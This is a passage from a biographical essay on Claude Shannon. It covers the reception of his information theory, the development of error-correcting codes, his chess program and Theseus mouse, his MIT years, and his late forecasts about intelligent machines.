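An average cannot be lower than every number that goes into it, so at least one list must do as well as the average. Shannon had therefore proved that good codes exist, and that nearly all random codes are good, without producing a usable one. A list of 2⁴⁰⁰ blocks is far too long to store or search. He admitted that, apart from trivial and limiting cases, nobody had found an explicit series of codes approaching the ideal. The method also causes a delay, because the receiver has to wait for a whole block before decoding any of it.

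The paper does contain one practical code, by Shannon's Bell Labs colleague Richard Hamming, for an artificial channel that corrupts at most one digit in every seven. Digits 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message. The sender chooses the other three so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- digits 4, 5, 6 and 7
- digits 2, 3, 6 and 7
- digits 1, 3, 5 and 7

For the message 1011, the sender transmits 0110011. If noise flips the sixth digit, the receiver gets 0110001 and finds an odd number of 1s in the first two groups and an even number in the third. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is 6 in base two, the position of the error. If each of the seven possible errors is as likely as no error, the capacity is 4/7 of a bit per digit, and Hamming's code reaches it exactly.

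Shannon also worked out the capacity of channels that carry continuous signals, such as telephone lines:

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

W is the bandwidth in hertz, P the average power of the signal and N that of the noise. Shannon assumed that the noise was spread evenly over the band, like the noise from heat in a circuit. Guizzo gives the bandwidth of a telephone call as about 3,000 hertz. If the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is 3,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 29,900 bits a second. Doubling the signal's power adds only about 3,000 bits a second. Doubling the bandwidth adds about 24,000, even though it lets in twice as much noise. Shannon acknowledged that Wiener and two others had reached similar formulas independently, though they interpreted them somewhat differently.

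Describing a continuous signal exactly would take infinitely many digits. In the last part of the paper, Shannon asked how few digits would be enough if the listener accepted a certain amount of error. He could calculate the answer only in a few simple cases, and he returned to the problem in 1959.

### Doubts about usefulness and rigour

Within weeks, universities, companies and military laboratories wrote to ask for copies. But David Slepian, a colleague in the mathematics department at Bell Labs, told Guizzo that few people really understood the paper at first and that "the old school of engineers thought it was nonsense". Engineers could fairly object that Shannon promised codes he could not supply. In a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues (2002) write that some engineers found the paper too mathematical and theoretical, while some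 mathematicians found it not rigorous enough.

The best-known complaint about the paper's lack of rigour came from Joseph Doob, a leading American probability theorist. In a 1949 review he called the discussion "suggestive throughout, rather than mathematical" and wrote that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". Shannon had partly conceded the point in the paper, writing that full rigour in the continuous case would obscure the main argument and that the liberties he took were justifiable "in all cases of practical interest".

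Others filled the gaps in Shannon's proofs. McMillan, who had been unable to follow Shannon's sketch in 1947, said he finally understood the problem when he read the paper. A few years later he restated the theory rigorously for statisticians. At MIT, Fano began teaching a course on the theory in 1951 and challenged his students to find better proofs. One of them, David Huffman, found the most efficient way to assign binary codes to a given set of symbols. Another MIT student, Amiel Feinstein, rigorously proved the noisy-channel theorem. The mathematicians Aleksandr Khinchin, in Moscow, and Jacob Wolfowitz, in the United States, completed other proofs.

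Doob was right that the paper did not prove everything it claimed. According to Thomas Cover, an information theorist who contributed to the 2002 memorial, a fully general proof of one result behind the compression theorem took more than thirty years. But Cover found that all of Shannon's assertions were correct and that others could complete the proofs along the lines Shannon had set out. Doob later counted his remark about honourable intentions as one of his two big regrets.

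Some mathematicians doubted that the subject belonged to mathematics. In his preface to the Russian translation, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov recalled that at an international congress in Amsterdam in 1954, American specialists in probability thought his interest in Shannon "somewhat exaggerated" because they saw the work as more technique than mathematics (quoted in Levashkin, Alexandrov and Guzmán-Arenas, *Kolmogorov's Legacy*, 2020). He added that such views hardly needed refuting any more. He agreed that Shannon had left the rigorous proofs of difficult cases to others, but called Shannon's intuition "amazingly accurate". Kolmogorov faced more opposition in the Soviet Union, where the authorities classed the theory with cybernetics, which they condemned as a false science. Cover says that even publishing a translation took special efforts.

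### The search for practical codes

The engineers' objection took longest to answer. By the mid-1960s, theorists had settled most of the mathematics, and some declared the field dead. The first full demonstration of a practical benefit came in 1968 with Pioneer 9, a NASA spacecraft that orbited the sun. Guizzo reports that its error-correcting code let Earth receive its signals from 40% farther away, and that achieving the same gain with better transmitters and receivers would have cost millions of dollars.

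These codes still fell well short of capacity. In the memorial, Andrew Viterbi, who designed one of the most widely used decoding methods, describes two lines of work. Algebraic codes were elegant and often useful but came nowhere near Shannon's limit. Very long codes closer to Shannon's random ones did better, but decoding them took an unmanageable amount of computation even at rates well below capacity.

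The breakthrough came in 1993, when the French engineers Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. The transmitter encodes the message twice, the second time with its digits in a different order, and the receiver has a decoder for each version. Each decoder estimates how likely each digit is to be 0 or 1, rather than deciding at once, and passes its estimates to the other. After several rounds, the two usually agree on the right message. Experienced coding theorists were sceptical at first, but the results proved correct.

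Robert Gallager of MIT had published another solution thirty years earlier. In his low-density parity-check codes, each check covers only a few digits, as in Hamming's code, but each block contains many checks. The receiver again improves its estimates in rounds. Computers in 1963 were too weak to make this practical. After turbo codes appeared, engineers revived Gallager's codes and refined them until they came very close to capacity. Viterbi also blames the long delay on a habit of proving theorems before trying things out.

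Effros and Poor wrote in 2017 that essentially every mobile phone used Viterbi's method, and that storage media relied on descendants of the algebraic Reed–Solomon codes. They credit turbo codes, the revived low-density codes, and the use of several antennas at once with making modern high-capacity data links possible. They also list newer families, such as polar codes. The limit still holds, but the engineers who doubted the theory in 1948 had a reasonable case for about twenty years because they lacked the necessary codes and hardware.

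### Weaver's essay and "The Bandwagon"

Most readers outside engineering met the theory in a 1949 book, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, whose title changed the paper's "A" to "The". Shannon and Weaver (1949) state in the preface that Shannon's part is the 1948 paper, with only small errors corrected and some references added. The other part is an essay of fewer than thirty pages by Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, a mathematician who had directed wartime research on fire control. Weaver explained the theory with less mathematics and suggested wider uses for it. The five-part diagram often called the "Shannon–Weaver model" was in Shannon's paper before Weaver wrote anything about it.

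Weaver originally wrote his chapter of the book for Chester Barnard, the foundation's new president. Guizzo quotes a letter of January 1949 in which Weaver told Shannon this and said he was thinking of offering a shorter version to a magazine. *Scientific American* published Weaver's article that July. Cover says that the publisher insisted on the chapter to make the book more accessible. The publisher may well have wanted it, but Guizzo's account is better documented.

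Researchers in other fields soon began to use bits to measure how people process information. They estimated the ear's capacity at about 10,000 bits a second and the eye's at about 4 million. In one experiment, psychologists timed people pressing buttons in response to lights. Reactions took 0.35 seconds when the lights conveyed one bit, 0.5 seconds for two and 0.65 for three. Shannon found this suggestive, and wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that people might, under certain conditions, use codes like those of information theory.

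Shannon's imitations of English interested linguists. In 1956 Noam Chomsky, then a linguist at MIT, argued that no process like Shannon's, which picked each word according to a limited number of earlier ones, could generate the grammatical sentences of a language. This was a serious objection to using these processes as a theory of grammar, but it did not affect Shannon's results on compression. A telegraph code based on how often letters and words occur saves time even if it cannot be used to identify grammatical sentences.

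The enthusiasm also produced much loose work. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, wrote that many of the first people to discuss the theory did not really understand it, and that most papers published on it up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work. Pierce had been Shannon's colleague at Bell Labs, so he was hardly neutral, but Slepian reached a similar verdict on attempts to apply the theory in other fields. He wrote in 1998 that many were honest, but that for the most part "only mirages were seen". Guizzo is more favourable and points to later uses in genetics, linguistics and investment.

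In 1955 the chairman of the American radio engineers' group on information theory asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon responded in March 1956 with a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" (quoted in Noll, *Claude E. Shannon*) and was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. He said the subject had been "sold, if not oversold". He also told authors in his own field to submit "only their best efforts", and only after they and their colleagues had criticised them carefully.

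## Thinking machines, MIT and the last decades, 1950–2001

By the time Shannon wrote "The Bandwagon" in 1956, he had spent about eight years working on machines that play games and learn. His first paper on the subject, about chess, is dated 8 October 1948, the month the second half of "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared. He presented the chess paper to a convention of radio engineers in March 1949 and published it a year later.

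### A program for chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) called the problem of writing a chess program "perhaps of no practical importance". He hoped that solving it would help with other problems, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls and designing circuits. Chess suited him because its rules and goal are exact, and because people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. If a machine could play well, he argued, people would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they mean by "thinking".

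In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. Shannon assumed that a player typically has 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰ possible games. He wrote that a machine checking one game every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶.

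A practical program therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate how good the resulting position is. Shannon offered a formula as an illustration. In shortened form, it is:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's. The first six are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights (n) and pawns. Weak pawns are counted by d (doubled), s (backward) and i (isolated), and legal moves by m. The king's weight of 200 makes losing it worse than any other loss.

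Suppose White has a king on g1 (column g, row 1), a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on e7 and pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h7. White's pawn on a2 is isolated because White has no pawn in the next column, b.

| | White | Black | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
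| Isolated pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 22 | 21 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | | +0.6 |

White is slightly ahead. A rook is worth two pawns more than a bishop, but Black's extra pawn and White's isolated one cancel most of the advantage.

The program chooses a move by assuming that the opponent will always make the best reply, a method now called minimax. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, regardless of what the other moves might gain if Black blundered. To look further ahead, the program works back from the final positions, taking the highest score at each of White's turns and the lowest at each of Black's.

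A chess program that examined every possible line three moves ahead for each side would have to score about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes at one per microsecond. It would also play badly, because it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and score the position as a queen ahead. Shannon preferred a design that followed checks and captures until the position settled, and skipped pointless moves. He cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

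Shannon credited the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo with an earlier chess machine, from 1914, that could win with a king and rook against a lone king. Fixed rules are enough for that ending, but none exist for the middle of the game, which Shannon's plan covered. He wrote that the plan's main weakness was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a second program that would adjust the weights according to the results of past games, though he thought the methods known at the time were impractical. Arthur Samuel of IBM made a similar idea work for draughts later in the 1950s.

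### Theseus, the maze-solving mouse

Shannon's next machine did learn, in a limited way. He built Theseus, a mechanical mouse, in 1950 with his wife Betty, a mathematician who had also worked at Bell Labs and completed the wiring of the first version. In *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of their biography *A Mind at Play*, Soni and Goodman (2017) describe the mouse as a three-inch piece of wood with three wheels and copper whiskers. A magnet moving under the maze floor pulled it along. Each time the whiskers touched a wall, a circuit of 75 relays sent it in another direction, until it reached a metal "cheese". Shannon pointed out that the maze was really solving the mouse, since the relays and the magnet were under the floor.

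The maze had 25 squares. For each square, two relays recorded the direction in which the mouse had last left it, since two on–off switches can distinguish four directions. If the mouse came back from a dead end, the direction of its new exit replaced the old one. The recorded directions therefore led to the cheese from any square the mouse had visited, without dead ends or loops, though not always by the shortest route. On a second run, the mouse went to the cheese without a mistake. If Shannon put it down in a square it had not visited, it searched until it reached one it had.

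When Shannon moved a wall, the mouse followed its old directions until it hit the new obstacle. It then searched from there, and the relays replaced the old directions with new ones. Outdated directions could also send the mouse round in circles, so Shannon added a circuit that detected this and started a new search.

In March 1951 Shannon showed Theseus, his maze-solving mouse, at one of the Macy conferences, which brought together engineers, psychologists and social scientists. Someone remarked that without the cheese, the mouse would keep searching in vain, and the social scientist Larry Frank replied, "It is all too human." The editors of the proceedings, however, thought the machine resembled some theorists' ideas about rats more than it resembled a rat. Their view seems fair, since Theseus could remember a route through one maze but learned nothing that would help it in another.

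Soni and Goodman write that the mouse was patented, but this is doubtful. The bibliography printed after Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987) in Shannon's collected papers lists no patent for it. It does list an August 1951 patent application for a "Control Apparatus", possibly the mouse, but Bell Labs dropped the application in 1954.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 Shannon and three younger researchers, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their proposal introduced the name "artificial intelligence", and most histories of the field begin with the workshop, held in 1956.

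Each of the four described what he wanted to work on. Shannon's first topic was how to build reliable computers and models of the brain from unreliable parts, which he compared to sending messages through noise. He had already studied this with his Bell Labs colleague Edward Moore, in a 1954 memorandum, "Reliable Circuits Using Crummy Relays".

Suppose a relay contact fails one time in ten. An engineer can replace it with four such contacts, arranged as two parallel branches of two in series. When the group should be closed, it fails only if both branches fail, which happens about 3.6% of the time. When it should be open, it fails only if both contacts in a branch close by mistake, which happens about 2% of the time. Replacing each of the four contacts with another group of four reduces the errors further, and repeating this with enough relays can make the circuit as reliable as anyone likes.

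Shannon's second topic was a series of brain models and matching environments. The first models would adapt to very simple environments, and later ones to more complex ones.

### The return to MIT

MIT invited Shannon to spend a semester as a visiting professor in 1956. According to Soni and Goodman's chapter *Professor Shannon*, he hoped for eight or ten students at his seminar on information theory, and forty people came on the first day. In one lecture he explained a result by John Kelly of Bell Labs about a gambler who receives tips over a noisy line. If the bets pay even money and nine tips in ten are right, the gambler should stake 80% of his money each time. His money then grows by a factor of about 1.44 per bet in the long run. The base-two logarithm of this factor is 0.531, which equals the capacity, in bits per digit, of a channel that gets one binary digit in ten wrong.

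MIT then offered him a permanent post, and Bell Labs made a counteroffer. Shannon chose MIT, partly for the long vacations and free hours, and wrote that after fifteen years at Bell Labs he felt he was "getting a little stale and unproductive". Accounts date the permanent post to 1956, 1957 or 1958. Soni and Goodman, who give the most detail, say he became a tenured professor on 1 January 1957 and then took a year's fellowship at Stanford. The obituary *Claude Elwood Shannon 1916–2001* dates his named chair, the Donner Professorship of Science, to 1958, so accounts that give 1958 probably refer to the chair rather than the start of his tenure. Bell Labs kept him on its payroll, and the connection lasted until 1972.

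Shannon supervised few students and once turned down more, saying, "I can't give advice to anybody." James counts three doctoral students, while other lists have five, perhaps because they include people he advised less formally. The students listed include Ivan Sutherland, whose program Sketchpad let people draw on a computer screen; Leonard Kleinrock, who worked on the mathematics of data networks; and the coding theorist Elwyn Berlekamp.

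Robert Gallager, then a graduate student at MIT, once brought Shannon a complicated design for a communication system. Shannon asked whether Gallager really needed one of his assumptions, then another, five or six times, until the problem looked almost trivial. They solved that simpler version and then put the assumptions back one by one.

### Honours, retirement and death

In 1966 Shannon received the Medal of Honor of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The White House announced his National Medal of Science that December, and President Johnson presented it on 6 February 1967, according to Soni and Goodman's chapter *Kyoto*. In 1973 the IEEE's information theorists created the Shannon Award and made him its first winner. Before his lecture in Ashkelon, Israel, he was so frightened that he would only go on stage with a friend. He won the first Kyoto Prize in basic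 sciences in 1985. James dates it to 1965, which must be a misprint because the prize did not exist then.

Shannon retired from MIT in 1978 and spent a term at All Souls College, Oxford. He kept working at home until Alzheimer's disease made it impossible, and he died on 24 February 2001, aged 84.

### Whether he withdrew

In 1961 Shannon published the first theory of channels that carry messages in both directions at once, and in 1967 he published two long papers with Gallager and Berlekamp. Roberts wrote in The New Yorker (2016) that Shannon had "retreated" by 1960, taking little part in his field and rarely publishing, but that date is slightly early.

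In 1948 Shannon had proved that codes with long enough blocks can make errors as rare as desired at any transmission rate below capacity, but engineers also needed to know how long the blocks had to be. In their 1967 papers, Shannon, Gallager and Berlekamp proved limits on how fast the probability of error can fall as the blocks get longer, even with the best possible code. At transmission rates close to capacity, random codes come about as near to these limits as any code can.

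Shannon published almost nothing after 1967. Minsky thought Shannon had left information theory because he felt he had proved all the important theorems. When Liversidge put this to him, Shannon answered, "No, I just developed different interests." He gave Horgan the same answer in November 1989, in *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, and said that "the intelligent-machine idea" had interested him more. But his former colleague Henry Pollak remembered telling him about a new development in communications. Shannon was briefly enthusiastic, then said, "I don't want to think that much anymore."

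Both accounts may be true of different years, but Shannon had also always disliked writing up his results. Irwin Jacobs, who later founded the chip company Qualcomm, recalled that visitors to Shannon's office would explain a new idea and watch him take an unpublished paper on it from a filing cabinet. Shannon and the mathematician Edward Thorp built a small computer to predict roulette by timing the ball and the wheel. It picked the correct half of the wheel two times in three at Shannon's house, but failed in Las Vegas because of practical problems.

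Some of the late typescripts are jokes, such as a plan to help Americans drive in England by surrounding them with mirrors. Others contain real mathematics. Around 1980 Shannon wrote a paper on juggling with this theorem:

B/H = (D + F)/(D + E)

B is the number of balls, H the number of hands, D the time a ball spends in a hand, F its time in the air and E the time a hand stays empty. Each ball is thrown once every D + F seconds, and each hand throws once every D + E seconds. Counting the throws by balls or by hands must give the same total, which proves the theorem. If D is 0.3 seconds and E is 0.2, a person juggling with two hands must keep each ball in the air for 0.45 seconds with three balls and 1.45 seconds with seven. The throws must rise about 25 centimetres with three balls and 2.6 metres with seven.

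Shannon withdrew from publishing and conferences but went on inventing. In *Development of Communication and Computing, and My Hobby* (1990), the printed text of his Kyoto lecture, he said that his life had been "largely controlled by information theory" since 1948.

Admirers think Shannon's part in early AI is underrated. (Roughly) Daily's *I visualize a time when we will be to robots what dogs* (2022) discusses an article by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who chose Shannon as the twentieth-century engineer who contributed most to present technology and wanted him credited for early AI as well. The chess paper is the best evidence for this view, since scoring positions and assuming the opponent would make the best reply remained the basis of chess programs for decades. The influence of Theseus is harder to trace.

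A. Michael Noll, who also worked at Bell Labs, complains that Shannon has become a cult figure. One former student said, "We all revered Shannon like a god." But Rheingold wrote in *Tools For Thought* (1985) that Shannon spent more time playing down the mythology around him than adding to it. The AI company Anthropic reportedly named its model Claude partly after him.

### What he expected of machines

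In a popular quotation, Shannon says that he visualizes a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and that he is rooting for the machines. The quotation joins two separate answers from his interview with Liversidge, which *Omni* published in a slightly different form in August 1987. Fehlinger (2001) shared it in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine* within a week of Shannon's death, and (Roughly) Daily repeated it in 2022.

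Liversidge asked whether Shannon found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong, and he replied, "I am rooting for machines. I have always been on the machines' side." Liversidge later asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, because he saw no limit to what machines could do. He could imagine a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

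In 1989 Horgan asked Shannon whether he worried about machines taking over some human functions. He said he was not really worried, and added, "I think so long as we build them, they won't take over."

Shannon told Horgan that machines might plausibly be "beyond humans" in a few decades, and told Liversidge that within a century or so they might do almost everything better than people. His answers about control were less consistent. When Liversidge asked about a robot president of the United States, Shannon answered "Could be!" and said he expected the country to be a totally different organization by then. His reassurance to Horgan depended on people continuing to build the machines, and he gave no reason why they always would.

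He had made more precise forecasts in 1984, when he proposed four goals for computer scientists to reach by 2001. Soni and Goodman report them:

| Goal for 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A program becomes world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, though it did not take his title |
| *The New Yorker* accepts a program's poem | No known case by 2001 |
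| A program proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers | Not met by 2001, but an AI-assisted proof came in November 2026 |
| A program picks stocks that earn 50% more than the prime rate, the interest banks charge their best customers | Arguably met in the 1990s by computer-driven funds such as Renaissance Technologies' Medallion, though people designed and ran their models |

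Soni and Goodman call Shannon about half right, counting chess and the fact that computers now carry out most stock trading. The investment funds are better evidence, because a computer can carry out trades without choosing good stocks. Shannon added that reaching the goals could begin "a phase-out of the stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race" in favour of computers, which his biographers take as only half a joke.

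In his Kyoto lecture the next year he went further, predicting that by 2001 machines would walk, see and think as well as people. No machine in 2001 came close to doing all three. In 1989 he told Horgan it would take a "few decades", which was a better guess, at least for mathematics, where the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 37 years later.
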